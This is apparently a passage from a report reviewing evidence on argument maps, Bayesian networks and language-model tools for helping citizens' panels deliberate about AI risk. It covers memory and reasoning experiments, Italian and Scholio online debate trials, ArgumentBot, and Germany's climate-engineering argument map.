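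Meyer reports no measured accuracy for AMTAIR and leaves a full validation for future work. The 70% to 80% figures in the thesis are the structural accuracy that Meyer thinks would make the system useful. Meyer says that AMTAIR found the main causal chain in Carlsmith's report and that its probabilities fell within the range of human readings, but gives no score for either.

In the thesis's most informative test, two experienced argument analysts independently mapped a paper on how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk, taking four to six hours each. They agreed almost perfectly on the main structure, but their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. One such gap was in their estimates of the chance of nuclear conflict if AI compromises political decision-making. AMTAIR processed the same paper in under two minutes, but speed doesn't help with the probabilities if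 the text doesn't contain enough information to determine them.

Errors can enter a model of an argument even when the numbers are explicit. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, another chapter of the thesis, summarises Carlsmith's argument as six steps with probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%, and gives a total of about 5%, but those numbers multiply to 6.4%. Readers can catch this error with a calculator, but they could not catch a similar one in a number that a language model had inferred from the word "significant".

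Meyer also shows how people might use a network to evaluate a policy, with mandatory safety certification as the example. Certification cuts the chance that a company deploys a misaligned system from 70% to between 10% and 20%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5% to 1.2%. This result follows almost entirely from the assumption that certification would be 80% to 90% effective, which Meyer bases loosely on regulation in other fields. A panel shown only the 1.2% figure might mistake it for a finding about the effect of certification.

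AMTAIR extracts an argument's structure more reliably than its probabilities, and Meyer says that some researchers used the structure alone. A panel could do the same and ask the argument's author to supply the probabilities.

### Cruxes from participants' own comments

Both systems analyse statements by experts who are not taking part in the deliberation. Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the AI Objectives Institute, instead uses language models to sort participants' own comments into topics and claims, with links back to the original words. It can also draft a crux statement for a topic, meant to divide participants into those who would agree with it and those who would not.

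A statement that divides people well isn't necessarily a crux, as Ana and Ben's dispute about dates showed. Panel members, unlike podcast guests, are available for questions, so a facilitator can read out the draft statement, ask for a show of hands, and then ask each side whether they would change their recommendation if they were wrong about it.

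## Tests of whether readers learn more from a map than from text

For more than twenty years, psychologists and philosophers have tested argument maps, mostly on university students. Different tests measure how well people recall the claims in an argument, understand how the claims connect, or judge whether the argument is sound. Readers recall more from a map than from text, at least for the first few minutes. Students who spend a semester building maps also get better at judging arguments, but nobody has shown how much of that improvement comes from the maps.

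Most of these studies report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary. With an effect size of 0.5, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 69% of the other group. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Remembering the claims

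In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010) gave 400 undergraduates ten minutes to study an argument about whether computers can think, adapted from Robert Horn's wall charts. Each student read a version with 30 or 50 claims, either as text or as a map. The map readers remembered more, whether or not the map was in colour.

*An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) reports three more experiments by the same team. The participants were first-year students whose only training was a 50-minute lecture on critical thinking and argument maps. After the study period, they saw statements from the argument, each followed by "because" or "but", and had to write in the missing reason or objection. The first experiment had 131 students and the second had 286, of whom 199 came back a week later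 for a second test. The effect sizes below are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Argument and test | Study time | Text | Map | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers can think, 30 claims, in a lecture hall | 10 min | 5.8 of 28 | 8.0 of 28 | 0.50 |
| The same, alone in a booth | 10 min | 4.3 of 28 | 6.2 of 28 | 0.57 |
| Aggression is biologically caused, 30 claims | 15 min | 7.8 of 24 | 10.8 of 24 | 0.76 |
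| The same argument, 50 claims | 15 min | 5.3 of 24 | 6.5 of 24 | 0.34 |
| 30 claims, one week later | | 6.3 of 24 | 7.6 of 24 | 0.33 |
| 50 claims, one week later | | 3.9 of 24 | 4.1 of 24 | 0.03 |

Even the best group earned less than half the marks. A week later, the map's advantage was no longer statistically significant, which matters for a panel whose weekend meetings may be a month apart. The advantage was smaller for the longer argument, though the difference between the two lengths could be due to chance. The team had expected maps to help most with the longer argument because it is harder to hold in mind.

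In the third experiment, 136 students read a 30-claim text about a US Supreme Court decision on the right to bear arms. One group then had 20 minutes to fill in twelve blank boxes on a map, a second to fill in twelve blank lines in an indented outline, and a third to take notes in their own way. The map group scored 9.4 out of 24, the outline group 7.8 and the note-takers 4.8. The difference between the map and outline groups was not statistically significant, and Dwyer and colleagues suspect that arranging the claims in levels matters more than the boxes and arrows. If so, an organiser could print a map as an indented list, like the small map about turning off a misbehaving system, with little effect on what readers learn.

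Panel members can also keep the page in front of them, so how quickly they find information on it may matter more than how much they remember. *Structsum Generation for Faster Text Comprehension* (2024) tested this with mind maps a language model made from short texts. People answering timed questions were right 97.7% of the time with the mind map and 94.3% with the text. The gain is small, and a mind map only shows which topics belong together, without marking reasons or objections.

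### Seeing how the claims connect

The first of the 2013 experiments also tested whether students had understood the argument. They saw twelve of its claims and said whether each supported or opposed the conclusion that computers can think. Random guessing would average 6 out of 12. Map readers averaged about 6.6 and text readers about 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 2010 study also found no comprehension advantage for maps.

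This is a surprisingly poor result, because the links on an argument map are supposed to show which side each claim is on. One reason may be that students took the test from memory, after the researchers had collected the maps. They also knew that a test was coming and may have memorised the boxes without thinking about the links. A link shows only how a claim bears on the box above it, so a reader has to follow the links to the top to work out whether the claim helps the conclusion. A rebuttal, for example, helps the conclusion by opposing an objection to it.

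Learning the notation takes longer than one lecture. Charles Twardy, a skeptic from Monash University, took over Tim van Gelder's course at the University of Melbourne partly to find out why its students did so well. He reports in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* that the most common mistake was to draw premises that work together as if they were separate reasons. On the small map about AI, this mistake would turn "People build very capable AI systems" into a complete argument for expecting a catastrophe. The students knew the Rabbit Rule by heart, but for the first half of the semester they probably broke it in some important way on any given map. Making maps is harder than reading them, but readers also need to tell premises that work together from separate reasons to follow an objection.

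Diagrams seem to help readers understand structure more when they accompany the text than when they replace it. *The effect of causal diagrams on text learning* reports two experiments with diagrams of causes and effects. In the first, readers given the text and a diagram understood the text's five causal sequences better than readers given only the text, even with equal study time. The second compared the diagram alone with the text alone and found no difference.

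Interviews with 24 people who used causal graphs alongside written explanations suggest how readers combine the two (*From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring*, 2026). Participants usually began with the graph, changing one box and watching which others changed. Twenty then used a plain written explanation to check which way an arrow pointed or when a relationship held. Participants wanted more text when the subject was unfamiliar, as AI will be for most members of a panel. Seven complained that explanations written as stories, with characters and a plot, added distracting detail.

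### Judging an argument

The evidence on judgment comes mainly from university courses in which students built maps for a whole semester. About 135 students took Twardy's course, which had no control group, and improved by 0.72 standard deviations on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, a multiple-choice test of reasoning. Van Gelder's students had gained about 0.8. The gains probably did not depend on van Gelder's enthusiasm for a method he had helped invent, because Twardy was new to teaching and thought the first half of the course had gone badly.

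Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled results from 26 argument-mapping courses and found an average gain of about 0.7. In the 15 courses with the most mapping practice, the gain was 0.85. For comparison, he cites one analysis in which students gained 0.11 from an ordinary semester at university, and another in which critical-thinking teaching of all kinds produced a gain of 0.34, about half the average for the mapping courses.

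That comparison is shaky because the studies it compares had different students, teachers and tests. Many of the 26 studies were unpublished, and van Gelder points out that nobody had run a large trial that randomly assigned students to a course with or without maps. The size of the gains may also depend on the test. When students in one research project took both the California test and the logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, their gains on the LSAT were a third as large.

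A later course produced a large gain on the harder test, which used LSAT questions. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) compared 105 first-year Princeton students who took a 12-week seminar on mapping arguments from philosophy papers with 56 students who did not, many of whom had wanted a place. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, and the others answered 0.5 more, an effect size of 0.71. Some of this may be because the seminar students started with lower scores and had more room to improve. Adjusting for starting scores reduced the advantage to 1.5 questions.

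Students from the seminar also wrote better essays. A grader who did not know who had written them compared 15 essays from the seminar with 44 from a lecture course with the same readings and topics. The effect size was 0.87, and the seminar students scored higher for understanding the arguments. Neither the LSAT nor the essays included maps, so the students had learned something they could use on ordinary prose.

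However, the seminar required students to practise for at least ten hours a week, or about 120 hours in all, with individual feedback from instructors. The comparison group received no training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the maps from that of so much close teaching. It is quite possible that 120 hours of careful outlining would have helped as much.

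One experiment did test judgment without a long course. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, showed 204 people answers from a language model, with the model's reasoning either as text or as an argument map. They measured trust calibration, or how well people's trust in an answer matched whether it was right. Maps improved calibration on verbal reasoning questions, especially hard ones and among people inclined to think analytically, but worsened it on visual reasoning questions.

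People preferred the format that led to worse judgments. They found maps more demanding and less satisfying for the verbal questions, but more engaging and helpful for the visual ones. An organiser who asks members which format they like could therefore choose the wrong one. Maps led to better judgments on the verbal questions, which is encouraging because arguments about AI risk are verbal. But the questions in the study had correct answers, and readers of an AI risk map have none to check their trust against.

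### Why large maps lose readers

Before the main experiment, Wang and colleagues watched ten people use a simpler version of their maps. All ten worked or studied at a research institution and used language models daily, yet several struggled. One complained of having to "keep dragging around" to see everything, and another could not tell what the lines meant. When a map became too crowded, participants preferred to go back to text.

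One of the ten suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five boxes each, or 9 to 20 boxes in total. Horn's charts have 801 arguments. Readers can follow text from one sentence to the next, but on a big map they have to decide where to look, find the box, and remember what was in the last one.

Large maps can also divide a reader's attention. Dwyer and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people learn less when they have to keep switching between a diagram and a separate text. A good argument map should reduce this problem because each reason sits next to the claim it supports. A map with numbered boxes that refer to a long report would make the problem worse. The finding that readers do best with a diagram and text together is compatible with this research if each passage of text is short and sits beside the part of the map it explains.

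The ten users wanted keywords in the boxes because full sentences felt like reading the text again. But each box on an argument map must state a claim, which keywords can't do. The finished version of Graphionale showed a shortened label in each box, displayed the full sentence when the user pointed at it, and let users open and close branches. A printed map can't hide sentences or branches until the reader wants them, so it has to have fewer boxes.

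Readers also take meaning from the layout. In *Show me your opinion* (2016), participants drew diagrams of arguments for and against a public issue so that a reader could tell which side they were on. Other participants then saw versions with the text, the colour or the graphic cues removed, and had to work out the position of the person who drew each one. They did best with both text and graphic cues, but the graphic cues alone also seemed very important. A mapper who gives one side more space or stronger colours may therefore reveal an opinion, or pass it on to readers, even if the text doesn't state it.

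### Untrained users and Bayesian networks

A probability tree or a Bayesian network asks more of its readers, because they have to understand the numbers as well as the claims. Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, explain such networks with a traveller who might be late. There is a 40% chance of traffic, which on its own causes a delay in 90% of cases, and an 80% chance of rain, which on its own causes a delay in 60% of cases. The traveller is on time only if neither causes a delay:

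(1 − 0.4 × 0.9) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.64 × 0.52 = 0.33.

The chance of a delay is therefore 67%. If the traveller leaves at a time when there is no traffic, it falls to 48%.

The network can also calculate how likely a cause is given its effect. If the traveller was late, the chance that there was traffic rises from 40% to 57%. If we then learn that it rained, that chance falls to 52%, because the rain alone may explain the delay. People often fail to make this last adjustment, which psychologists call explaining away, but the software makes it automatically.

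Cruz and colleagues tested BARD, a program funded by the US intelligence community's research agency to help analysts reason about uncertain evidence. Twenty-nine people built networks with it after 3.5 hours of training. Another 30 wrote their answers in a blank document after 1.5 hours of general training in reasoning with probabilities. Everyone had 2.5 hours for each of three problems. On the problems' direct questions, the BARD users earned 48% of the marks and the others 20%, an effect size of 1.62. The effect size was 0.85 when marks for explanations were included. These are large effects for half a day's training, but the BARD users still missed more than half the marks and had two hours more training than the others.

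A second experiment, *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb et al., 2020), began with 256 people and randomly assigned 198 to teams using BARD and 58 to work alone with ordinary office software. The teams had two hours of training beforehand, and both groups could attend online seminars that went through model answers. Over five weeks, the BARD teams did much better than the individuals on all three problems, with effect sizes of 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4.

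We can't tell how much of this was due to the networks, because only the BARD users had teammates. Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that teams with ordinary software could have beaten the BARD teams, but they did not test any such teams. About half of each group also dropped out before the end, and those who stayed may have been the ones who felt most capable.

Members of a panel are more likely to be shown a finished Bayesian network than to build one. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, taught the basic ideas to 124 people from varied backgrounds, most of whom understood them, and showed them predictions from such networks. Adding a written account of how the evidence had changed each prediction improved people's understanding and trust, though they had often thought the predictions were justified even without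 an explanation. If a network is built on a bad assumption, a clear explanation could make people trust it too much.

### From students to an assembly

None of these experiments used a map of AI risk. The closest topic was whether computers can think, an argument that students studied for ten minutes and barely understood. The participants were also unlike the members of an assembly. Most were undergraduates, and in the first BARD experiment 37 of the 59 participants had a degree. In all three of the 2013 experiments, students with better verbal reasoning remembered more. Members of an assembly chosen to resemble the population would vary much more in this ability, and the weaker readers might need the most help with the notation.

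Time is another obstacle. An assembly that met for six weekends, eight hours a day, would have 96 hours in total, which is less than the Princeton students spent on mapping alone. Its members could not expect the same improvement in judgment. They could manage the half day of training that the BARD users had, but those users worked on problems that supplied every probability they needed. Korb and colleagues compare their software to a calculator, which gives the right answer if people enter the right numbers. Experts on AI risk disagree about what the right numbers are. A network could show a member what follows from Ana's figures and from Ben's, but it would give no reason to prefer either.

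A cautious organiser could use this evidence by giving assembly members a map of no more than about 20 claims, written in full sentences with a short explanation beside each part, and letting them keep it for the whole assembly. A facilitator could spend half an hour explaining the difference between joint premises and separate reasons, since even students who had studied it for weeks got it wrong.

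An organiser could also test the map before relying on it. Half of a pilot group would get Ana and Ben's table, and the other half the same facts in prose. Both halves would then say which claim accounts for most of the disagreement, and what the two experts' estimates would be if people could always turn off a system that misbehaved. The organiser can check these answers the same day, which would not be possible if the question were whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

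## Trials of argument maps in online public discussion

The students in those tests had no stake in the arguments they studied. In the spring of 2012, supporters of Italy's Democratic Party used an argument map to debate a question they cared about, how Italy should elect its parliament. They wrote the map themselves, while other supporters debated the same question on an ordinary forum. In several later trials, tools that add structure to online discussion often made it more focused or more polite, but people rarely enjoyed it more and sometimes enjoyed it less.

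### The Democratic Party's debate on electoral law

The map was on the Deliberatorium, a website that Mark Klein of MIT developed to help large groups argue in an organised way. According to *From Shouting Matches to Argument Maps* (Klein, Spada and Paulson, 2023), an online community within the party wanted a way to consult members between elections. A rival party, the Five Star Movement, was already attracting supporters by promising them a say online. The community's leaders chose electoral law as the topic because it was in the news and did not divide members neatly along ideological lines.

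After a month of advertising, 640 people had signed up. According to Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015), two thirds were men, and 58% had more than a high-school education, compared with 33% of the Italian population. The advertisements had made clear that the exercise was for research and would have little influence on the party's programme.

The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups of 160, balanced for traits such as age, sex, education and interest in the topic. Two groups used the map and two used the forum. Many volunteers held positions in the party, so the researchers also balanced the number of influential people in each group. The community's four top leaders took part under pseudonyms.

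All the groups discussed the same three questions: what electoral law Italy should adopt, what else people should ask about the electoral system, and what the party should debate in future. The map followed the IBIS format, with ideas under each question and arguments for and against each idea. Users had to write a separate post for each idea and find the right place for it, and no point was supposed to appear twice. They saw a tree of titles, opened the ones that interested them, and rated posts from one to five stars. They could also express feelings in casual comments, which did not appear on the map and so did not clutter the argument.

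The forum ran on the same software but without the map. People started threads under the three questions and replied to one another as they would on any other site.

Ten graduate students moderated the discussions. On the map, each new post stayed hidden from other users until a moderator had checked it. Moderators moved misplaced posts, corrected arguments that users had labelled "for" instead of "against", and wrote to people whose posts were unclear. Users could reject changes to their posts. On the forum, moderators only removed spam and abuse. Because the map groups had much more help as well as a different format, the trial can't fully separate the effects of the two.

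The debate lasted three weeks, followed by a week of voting. The researchers logged every action and asked participants 19 questions about how easy the site was to use, how well people understood one another and how well they worked together. Afterwards, moderators turned the forum threads into argument maps so the researchers could compare the content.

### What the map and the forum produced

| | Map | Forum |
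|---|---|---|
| People who completed the debate | 152 | 152 |
| Average logins per user | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Ideas | 78 | 290 |
| Moderators' time during the debate | 42 hours | 3 hours |
| Time to turn the result into a map | none | 160 hours |

*Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2018) reports that a forum produced more activity and more ideas than an argument map, and that forum users rated the collaboration more highly. The map had fewer "self-referential" arguments, in which people support their own ideas, and its users viewed and rated other people's posts more.

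Klein, Spada and Paulson add that the map had more than twice as many arguments per idea as the forum. This counts in the map's favour, because its users examined each idea more closely, but it doesn't mean that they argued more overall. The forum had 3.7 times as many ideas, so the map would have needed 3.7 times as many arguments per idea to match the forum's total number of arguments.

Part of the forum's lead in the number of ideas also came from repetition. *Reply structure and participation in online conversations enabled by argumentation platforms* (Quinto, 2020) studied who replied to whom and found that the forum had more redundant ideas and a few speakers at the centre of the discussion. The map did more to connect people from different subgroups.

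The 2018 article and the 2023 chapter share authors and data but emphasise different results. The article's main findings are that forum users were more active and more satisfied, while the chapter stresses that engagement was nearly identical and that people interacted more on the map. Both can be true because "activity" covers several things. Forum users wrote more, map users viewed and rated more, and the difference in how often people returned was not statistically significant.

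The chapter has weaker support for its inference from the return visits that people found the map equally valuable. The participants' own survey answers suggest otherwise. Participedia suggests they may have kept returning because they knew they were part of a research project. Loyalty to the party could have had the same effect. Members of a citizens' assembly have also made a commitment, and most would probably turn up for the next weekend even if they disliked the map, so their attendance wouldn't show that it is working.

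The chapter gives more convincing advice, which is to use a forum for collecting new ideas and a map for weighing options that are already well defined. A panel could apply this by holding an open discussion of what worries people about AI before anyone draws a map.

### Who dropped out

An early report by Klein, Spada and Calabretta, *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation*, puts the number of party members involved at over 400. According to later accounts, 640 people signed up, of whom 373 logged in at least once, 304 completed the debate and 95 answered the final survey.

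A total of 194 people posted at least once, which is 30% of those who signed up and 52% of those who logged in. A common rule of thumb for online forums is that 1% of people start discussions, 9% respond and 90% only read. The party's volunteers posted at a much higher rate, but they had signed up specifically to take part in a debate.

The same number of people completed the debate in each format, so the map's difficulty doesn't seem to have driven more people away. But the formats may have lost different kinds of people, such as those who find writing hard from the map and those who dislike quarrels from the forum. Everyone in the trial had also volunteered, so the result may not hold for an assembly chosen by lot, which would include people who would never have signed up for three weeks of written argument about electoral law.

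The satisfaction ratings are less reliable than the dropout figures because they come from only 95 people. The people most frustrated with either site may not have stayed to answer 19 questions about it.

### Scholio and the tone of discussion

Paolo Spada, who helped design the Italian trial, later worked on a larger one called Scholio. The University of Westminster's *Scholio* describes the aim as more reasoned and "intellectually humble" discussion of online news. Researchers randomly assigned people to different platforms, including the Deliberatorium and Pol.is. On Pol.is, people post short comments and respond to other people's, and the software groups participants who respond similarly. The team chose these two platforms because they differ so much. Deliberatorium users must give fairly dispassionate reasons, while Pol.is leaves more room for other kinds of comment, including emotional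 ones.

Half of the groups also received instructions to consider the perspective of people they disagreed with. Each platform had groups with and without these instructions, so the researchers could test the effects of the platform and the instructions separately, and whether the two worked better together. They planned to measure engagement, ease of use, the quality of discussion and participants' humility, as Morrell, Smith and Spada explain in *The Potential of Argument Visualisation Platforms to Promote Humility in Public Discourse*.

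*The Effects of Argument Visualization Platforms and Empathy Induction on Emotions* (Morrell, Spada and Smith, 2022) reports on a trial with more than 1,500 participants from around the world. Neither the platforms nor the empathy instructions significantly reduced the negative feelings participants reported. Further analysis suggested that this was likely because participants were unfamiliar with the platforms and frustrated by them. If so, argument maps might reduce negative feelings once people are used to them, but the trial doesn't show that they would.

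In a related experiment, reported in *The medium is the message*, Klein and Majdoubi (2024) found that a map can improve what people write. They randomly assigned more than 800 people to discuss eight newspaper articles for two weeks, either on the Deliberatorium or on a forum. The data probably come from Scholio, since the discussions were also about news, a Templeton programme on intellectual humility funded the work, and Klein and Majdoubi thank Spada.

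Nobody moderated either site, which makes this a useful check on the Italian trial. There, posts on the map were about half as toxic on average as posts on the forum, but moderators had checked every map post before other users saw it. Without moderators, map posts still scored lower for toxicity. Google's Perspective software, which estimates how toxic a comment is on a scale from 0 to 1, gave them an average of 0.14, compared with 0.19 for forum posts, an effect size of about 0.35 (between small and medium). Posts that scored above 0.3 were twice as common on the forum.

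Klein and Majdoubi think the reason is competition for attention. In a long thread, people may exaggerate or insult others to get noticed. On a map, each point has its own place and appears only once, so people have less to gain by doing this. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only how toxic the posts were, not why. The statistical test also treats every post as independent, though a single rude participant may have written many of them. The software that scored toxicity is poor at spotting sarcasm. Klein also owns stock in a company that sells an earlier version of the Deliberatorium.

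More polite discussion might bring in people who would otherwise stay silent. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse* reports that toxic discussions put some people off, though they may make others more active. But in Klein and Majdoubi's experiment, map users wrote fewer posts than forum users (812 versus 915).

### Less structure for the user

Few people outside small communities use argument-mapping tools. Jeuris (2018) blames research systems that overemphasize analysis and structure, when everyday argument is an informal exchange. Two recent projects tried to keep some of the benefits of structure while asking less of participants.

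BCause is an online discussion tool that keeps the positions and arguments of an IBIS map but lets people reply directly to one another, as they would on social media. Before arguing for or against a position, users move a slider to show how strongly they agree with it. They can also fill in a "reflection card" to record, for example, whether they trust the information and how much they expect the group to agree.

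In *BCause*, Anastasiou and De Liddo (2023) tested four versions of the discussion tool on 216 paid participants. One looked like a messaging app, with posts in chronological order. Another added the argument structure, a third added the slider and the card, and the full version also had direct replies. Three groups of 18 used each version without a moderator. Afterwards, participants answered 20 questions about how engaging the discussion was and how well they could make sense of it.

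The answers showed no statistically significant differences. Anastasiou and De Liddo take this as a promising sign that structure doesn't overload people. But with only 54 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction. It also provides little evidence about dropout, because participants had to contribute at least twice to complete the paid task.

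The versions differed more clearly in how connected participants were. Each participant had an average of 2.7 connections in the messaging version, 3.4 with the argument structure and 4.3 in the full version. The messaging groups were also more likely to split into separate conversations. Part of this difference may come from the format, because an argument has to attach to somebody's position, which creates a connection, while a message can stand alone. The figures also come from only three groups per version, and more connections don't necessarily mean less polarisation.

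ArgumentBot goes further by adding missing arguments to a discussion without showing participants any structure. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) first asked 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society about the use of AI in healthcare and listed their arguments. Groups of four or five people in the UK then discussed the subject in a chatroom for ten minutes, some with the bot and others without. In the groups with the bot, a language model checked after two, five and eight minutes which arguments on the list nobody had mentioned, picked one at random and posted it with the words "Have you considered".

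The researchers ran the experiment with 1,786 people and then again with 2,611. They gave the bot different labels to see whether its apparent role mattered. The table shows the average number of different arguments per group, excluding the bot's messages.

| Label on the bot | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
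| AI moderator | not tested | 16.6 |
| AI participant | not tested | 16.4 |

The bot supplied three arguments, and the groups made one or two more than they would have otherwise, so people may have just been repeating its arguments. The effect was most reliable when the bot appeared as a moderator. In the second experiment, neither participant label significantly increased the number of arguments each person made. Telling people that the bot was an AI made no significant difference.

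The bot did not change how evenly people shared the conversation. In the second experiment, however, ratings of how well the discussion represented people's views were almost 0.2 standard deviations lower with either kind of moderator than with no bot, and people also felt they had less opportunity to contribute. These effects are small, but they are the opposite of what Vuk and colleagues had predicted. The bot may have seemed intrusive in such a short conversation, since it chose arguments without considering what people were talking about at the time. Its list also contained expert and mainstream arguments, so it would not have raised more unusual views.

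### How much moderation a map needs

Moderators spent 42 hours on the Italian map, or about 17 minutes for each person who completed the debate. They did most of that work in the first week, while users were learning the format. A forum takes much less time if the organisers only want a discussion. If they also want a map, the forum's total rises to 163 hours, because somebody has to sort the posts afterwards.

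That comparison dates from 2012, and language models can now do some of the sorting. In the podcast study, human checkers accepted nearly all the reasoning chains that models had extracted from summaries. Those summaries covered long interviews with well-known guests, and short posts by people new to a subject may be harder to interpret. Still, it may no longer make sense to have participants build a map just to save the organisers' time.

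Klein and Majdoubi's map had no moderators, and more than 80% of its users followed the format. That is a good rate for people with no training, but up to a fifth of users did not follow the format, and a misplaced post can mislead readers. For example, someone might object on the small map about AI that people can always turn off a misbehaving system. If they attached this objection to the conclusion, it would wrongly seem to answer the argument about terrorists and pathogens as well.

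ArgumentBot needs no moderator during the discussion, but people have to prepare its list of arguments beforehand. They choose the experts, read their answers and decide what counts as a separate argument. An error at that stage affects every group that uses the list.

### Writing a map and reading one

None of these trials tested giving people a finished map, which members of an assembly would probably receive with their briefing papers. Members wouldn't have to decide where a point belongs or wait for a moderator to approve it, so they would avoid much of the work that map users in the trials had to do. Moderators would do their work in the months before the assembly meets.

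People who only read a finished map might also miss some of the benefits. Klein, Spada and Paulson suggest that map users made fewer arguments for their own ideas because the format encouraged them to compare each idea with everyone else's before posting it. A reader has no such reason to compare. The most useful insight from the 2026 map of the doom debate also came while its makers were drawing the tree. The more polite tone on the Deliberatorium may have come from the rules for posting, in which case a printed map would not improve the tone of a discussion around a table.

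An assembly could combine the two by giving members a short finished map, letting them talk as they normally would, and having a trained mapper add their points. At the Italian rate, an assembly of 100 people would need about 28 hours of the mapper's time. The real figure could be quite different, since the mapper would have to pick claims out of speech but would not have to teach anyone to use a website.

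A facilitator could also use the map as a checklist, roughly as ArgumentBot used its list. If a table had discussed whether companies will build safe systems but not whether anyone could turn off an unsafe one, the facilitator could raise the second question at a natural pause. Waiting for a pause might avoid some of the resentment that the bot caused by interrupting on a timer. The checklist would work only if the facilitator also wrote down arguments missing from the map. Otherwise, the facilitator would keep steering every table back to what the experts had already thought of.

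The mapper would have to interpret what people meant and could easily get it wrong. The Italian moderators had instructions to stay neutral, and nobody complained about them, but Participedia warns that a moderator's opinions could still affect where posts end up. The people who wrote the posts could see and reject any changes to them. In an assembly, the mapper could read each new box aloud to the member who made the point and ask whether it was what they meant.

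## Maps used in policy advice and citizens' panels

The people who debated electoral law in Italy knew their map would have little influence on the party's programme. By contrast, Germany's research ministry paid for a map in 2010 because it wanted advice on climate engineering, large-scale technical intervention to offset climate change, such as putting sulphur particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight or capturing carbon dioxide from the air. As with AI risk, experts were arguing about possible global harm from something nobody had yet done on that scale.

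### The climate engineering map

The ministry commissioned six teams, on subjects from atmospheric physics to international law. Gregor Betz, a philosopher of science at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and his colleague Sebastian Cacean covered the ethics. They compiled a bibliography of the debate, drew a first map from it, and presented the map at a symposium in September 2010 and a workshop that November, then revised it in response to the comments (Betz and Cacean 2012, *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering*). The experts who checked the map were therefore commenting on a draft, which is easier than building a map from nothing.

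The main thesis is that research into a climate engineering technology ought to begin immediately. The central argument for it depends on three disputed premises:

- The technology should be ready for use at some future time.
- The side effects of the research are negligible compared with the value of having it ready.
- No better alternative to immediate research would make it ready in time.

These premises form a single reason, but there are also independent reasons. For example, research could reveal a technology's dangers and so prevent governments from using it too hastily. Someone who thinks using the technology would always be wrong can still accept that reason.

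More than a dozen technologies count as climate engineering, and an objection to one may not apply to another. Betz and Cacean wrote "T" wherever an argument mentioned a technology and "R" wherever it mentioned a kind of research, rather than drawing a separate map for each technology. Readers have to fill in both letters before judging whether a premise is true. The word "AI" caused a similar problem in the 2026 map of the doom debate because it covered both a superintelligence and an old chess computer. A placeholder would have made users specify which they meant.

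Betz and Cacean's map in *The Moral Controversy about Climate Engineering* contains more than a hundred arguments. That is far too many for a newcomer, but the overview shows only seven theses and seven groups of arguments, and each chapter covers one part of the debate in detail. Fourteen boxes is within the limit that one user of the Graphionale maps suggested. Most of the arguments are sketches of a sentence or two, often with a source. The poster version, for instance, summarises an argument that pollution shows a lack of respect even if someone later neutralises all the damage. Betz and Cacean broke only selected arguments down into premises, so for most of the map a reader can't see which step an objection attacks.

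### What a position commits its holder to

After drawing the map, Betz and Cacean worked out what each of four possible positions would require its holder to accept or reject. This is the most original part of the German work. They chose the four positions purely as illustrations.

| Position | Main reasons | What its holder must reject |
|---|---|---|
| Develop ways to brighten ocean clouds | This is easier and more efficient than cutting emissions | The thesis that cutting emissions takes priority, and all five arguments for it |
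| Study ocean fertilisation, but only to learn its risks | Using it would be wrong, and research will discourage hasty use | The premise that it should be ready for use, and the objection that a moratorium would serve just as well |
| Don't develop sulphur-particle methods | They pass risks to future generations, and the world can't give informed consent | Every argument for developing them |
| Develop machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air | Ambitious climate targets are out of reach without them | Every argument that using them would be wrong |

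People can reject an argument by naming a premise they think is false, without having to prove it false. This keeps the exercise short and shows an official which questions to ask next. For example, someone who favours studying ocean fertilisation has to maintain that the research won't do serious harm of its own, such as by weakening efforts to cut emissions. That is partly an empirical question, and an economist or political scientist may know something about it.

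A citizens' panel could also check its draft recommendations against claims its members have already accepted. For example, some members might back emergency shutdown rules because they doubt that companies could stop a misbehaving system. That reason conflicts with the claim that people can always turn such a system off. If any of these members accepted that claim in an earlier session, the facilitator can point out the conflict before the vote.

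All four positions in the table can be coherent, though, and the map doesn't show which is right. Betz, who defends the neutrality of such maps, intended this. The map also can't supply an argument that the debate lacks. Betz and Cacean found that nobody had explained how to weigh a list of side effects when some are certain, some probable and some only possible, so two officials could agree on every side effect and still disagree about whether the total was negligible.

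### What the ministry did with it

The six teams held four workshops and merged their work into one report for the ministry, *Gezielte Eingriffe in das Klima*. Rickels, Klepper and colleagues (2011) say in the preface that the argument maps connected the report's different parts. Betz (2013) adds in *Mapping the climate engineering controversy* that the chapters on physics, governance and other empirical subjects all refer to the arguments they bear on. A reader of the physics chapter can therefore find out why a result matters to the decision. Such references would be useful in briefing papers on AI, which may give a panel ten pages on how language models work without indicating which dispute those pages help to settle.

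Georg Schütte, a state secretary at the ministry, wrote in the foreword that cutting emissions and adapting to climate change would still take priority. He also wrote that further research should improve the government's ability to assess climate engineering, not prepare for its use. The map makes the same distinction between these two purposes of research. But Schütte didn't attribute his view to the map, and the ministry may have held it before commissioning anything.

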